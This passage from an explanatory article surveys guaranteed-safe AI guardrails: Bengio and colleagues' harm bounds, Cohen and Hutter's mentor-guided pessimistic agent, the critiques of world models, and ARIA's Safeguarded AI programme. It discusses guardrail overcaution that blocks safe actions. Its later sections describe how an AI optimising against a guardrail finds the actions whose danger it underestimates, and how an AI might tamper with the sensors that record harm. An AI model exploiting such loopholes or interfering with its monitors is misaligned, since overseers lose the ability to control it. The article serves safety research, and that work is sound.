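Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an arm, and many episodes ended in an explosion. It blocked almost every arm when α was near 0, which led to few explosions but little reward. Intermediate values balanced safety and reward, but they performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

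In this test, the guardrail was useful only at these middling values of α, which are too large for the theorem to cover. For 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a value of 0.1 is about 2,000 times too large. Once α exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee at all.

At the start of an episode, all the posteriors are equal, so the tenth theory on the list has exactly a tenth of the running total. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only ten of the 1,024 theories, and the chance that the true one is among them is about 1%.

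A guardrail can overestimate the probability of harm when the true theory is missing from the set, because a false theory may predict more harm than the true one. Bengio and colleagues found that for larger values of α, the highest probability of harm in the set matched or exceeded the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this was mostly due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

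The risk limit for each action also matters. Even a guardrail given the true theory let many episodes end in an explosion when the limit was 10% per step. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

### What a smaller prior costs

Ten yes-or-no unknowns are very few to describe the world with. Each additional unknown doubles the number of theories and halves the α the theorem allows.

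This does not mean the evidence needed also doubles. Suppose a false theory's prediction for an arm is off by 1, which is also the standard deviation of the noise. Each time the AI tries that arm, the odds against the false theory typically grow by a factor of about 1.65. The table shows how many trials it typically takes before the guardrail drops the false theory, if both theories started with the same prior and the true one now has nearly all the probability.

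| Yes-or-no unknowns | Equally likely theories | α must be below (for δ = 0.05) | Trials needed to drop the false theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0125 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00005 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.00000005 | 34 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² | 145 |

The number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of unknowns. With ten unknowns, 20 trials of one arm would use most of a 25-step episode, which helps explain why the guardrail stayed so cautious when α was near 0. An AI that had already made thousands of relevant observations could satisfy the theorem and still have a small set.

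But if two theories agree about everything the AI has seen and disagree only about an action it has never tried, their relative probabilities do not change, however long it waits. If one of them predicts harm, the guardrail keeps blocking the action unless evidence from elsewhere rules that theory out. This is useful when the action is dangerous, but wasteful when it is safe. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

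Computation is another obstacle, because no computer can check 10³⁰ theories one by one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, but they say that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posteriors.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Letting someone else try new things first can limit an agent's overcaution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an AI agent that can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The mentor may be a person or an existing system that the designers consider safe.

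The agent ranks its theories by posterior and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β. For the water plant, β = 0.9 keeps A, B and C, which add up to 95%. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these theories. Before acting, it samples a theory and a model of the mentor from their posteriors and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

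Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that an agent with β close enough to 1 probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a "disaster theory" for each possible event. For a chlorine leak, the disaster theory matches the real world exactly until the first leak, after which the reward is zero for ever. No observation before a leak can therefore distinguish this theory from the true one. If β is large enough, the disaster theory stays in the set, and any plan that causes a leak has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

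Designers choose a collection that contains every theory a computer can work out within certain limits on time and memory, so they do not have to write the theories themselves. The collection includes a disaster theory for every event simple enough to detect.

A small prior is a problem here too, because the chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the disaster theory's prior. If that prior is one in a million, keeping this bound to 5% requires β to be at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the evidence eliminates most rival theories. But this evidence cannot make the disaster theory more probable relative to the true one. If the disaster theory started out a thousand times less probable than the true one, β must still be at least about 0.99995.

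The same argument applies to harmless events, so an agent this cautious would be as reluctant to cause the plant's first improvement in efficiency as its first leak, if both are equally simple to describe. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

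The mentor's judgement therefore replaces part of the safety specification. If the mentor causes a leak, the agent loses this protection against causing another. The performance guarantees also hold only in the limit, so nobody knows how long the agent will need help. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an ideal to approximate, because running it is intractable unless the collection of theories is very simple.

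### When the true theory is missing

Both designs assume that the true theory is in the collection from the start. The gambling machine met this assumption because the experimenters built it from one of the 1,024 theories.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when no candidate theory is true. Suppose one theory says that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other says 30%, but the coin is actually fair. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails can easily differ by 10, which makes one false theory nearly 5,000 times as probable as the other. As the tosses continue, the probabilities swing for ever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other. A posterior measures how well a theory has done compared with its rivals, so a high posterior does not show that the theory is true.

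A larger collection of theories is more likely to contain the truth, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious and harder to compute. Cohen and Hutter point out that the collection could include every probabilistic theory that a computer can simulate, which they consider large enough to make the assumption that it contains the truth innocuous. Because priors must add up to 1, a larger collection leaves less for each theory. If the prior halves with each additional bit needed to describe a theory, one that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, as in the last row of the table. A realistic description of a chemical plant would take far more bits.

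### An agent that searches for errors

An AI's choice of action can depend on where its guardrail is wrong, unlike the weights in a cargo hold, which do not depend on where the planner's uncertainty set is wrong. If the AI looks for the most profitable action that its guardrail allows, and dangerous actions are often profitable, it will tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates, even if it does not intend to cause harm.

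Suppose a guardrail wrongly allows one in 10,000 dangerous actions. If an AI proposes a single dangerous action at random, the guardrail almost certainly stops it. If the AI considers 50,000 such actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail would allow at least one of them is 99.3%. An AI that tests them all against the guardrail can then choose one that the guardrail allows.

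Bengio and colleagues' theorem protects against this kind of search if its assumptions hold. While the true theory is in the set, the guardrail does not underestimate the danger of any action, so there is no such error to find. The 5% probability of failure applies to the whole run, not to each action separately. But if the true theory drops out of the set, the guardrail may underestimate the danger of many actions at once.

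The theorem does not apply if the true theory is not in the collection or if a neural network only estimates the probabilities. Attackers can find errors in neural networks, such as image classifiers, that random noise would almost never reveal. Bengio and colleagues leave open how designers could ensure that the AI has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

The guardrail offers partial protection against an AI that interferes with the records of harm. One theory might predict real harm, while another predicts only whether a sensor records it. They make the same predictions while the sensor works, so observations don't change their relative probabilities. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor.

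### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Critics doubt that engineers can build a suitable world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that certain kinds of internal bug would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but the proof did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

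Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data are also missing. A project that took years mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting the effects of new DNA is far beyond the state of the art. Social effects may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it.

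Defenders reply that many useful guarantees require much less. Martínez Suñé points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the actual temperature is 20 degrees or 45. That prediction is enough if the specification requires the temperature to stay below 60.

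The disagreement is therefore about whether such a model can be accurate without being so loose that it rules out every useful action. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds calls this hope "risible" but says that a demonstration would be welcome. Another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. A model in which the reader of a message might do anything is certainly accurate, but it would stop the chatbot from sending any messages. A narrower model requires a psychologist to rule out some reactions, and an AI skilled at persuasion might produce one of them.

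Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out a complicated plan against human interests must be able to predict the world well. But an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people examine those assumptions.

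#### Narrow tasks and partial models

Defenders also propose to limit what the AI may do. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests that a DNA synthesizer should make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Checking a sequence against a list requires no model of the human body, so Dickson's objection does not apply to it. The objection is fair to a more ambitious example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which the verifier would judge the risk of new sequences. With the list, however, the synthesizer would not make even harmless new sequences until the board had approved them.

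Bengio and colleagues hope that a guardrail could eventually use partial theories instead of a complete theory of the world, much as a cautious person thinks of a few specific ways a plan could go wrong. They have not yet derived bounds for partial theories, so their theorem does not cover such a guardrail.

#### Checking the model during operation

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the world model's predictions with what happens. If the two differ, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the AI's operations to a safe state. Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitoring but says it would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. However, a proof holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can test whether it is.

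Monitoring would help with the coin. Suppose 100 tosses give 55 heads. The theory of 70% heads is then almost certain compared with its rival, but under that theory the chance of 55 or fewer heads was only about 0.1%. A monitor that checked the theory's prediction without comparing it with the rival's would raise an alarm. Monitoring cannot reveal an error that produces no unusual observations until the harm occurs, as when a disaster theory is true.

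Running an AI for shorter periods also reduces reliance on the model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality over 100 steps, but this lower bound falls to 37% over 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest running an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

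### From gatekeepers to verified software

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that allows only verified actions.

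The programme has since narrowed its applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled plans to spend £18 million on specialized AI systems because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon be able to do the same work. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in the physical world and chose cybersecurity as its first priority. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

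Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain longer-term aims, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The critics' objection is weakest for software, because a program is already a system of symbols and a model of it can be nearly exact. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, verified software components also withstood long attempts by experts to break into real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. But this success is only weak evidence that anyone could build a guardrail for an AI that deals with people or biology.

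AI is also making proofs easier to find, which could remove much of the labour that has kept verification rare. But as Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a proof about a real system is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. If the world model for the water plant leaves out a corroded valve, an AI can prove that a chemical dose is safe in the model even though the real valve may leak.
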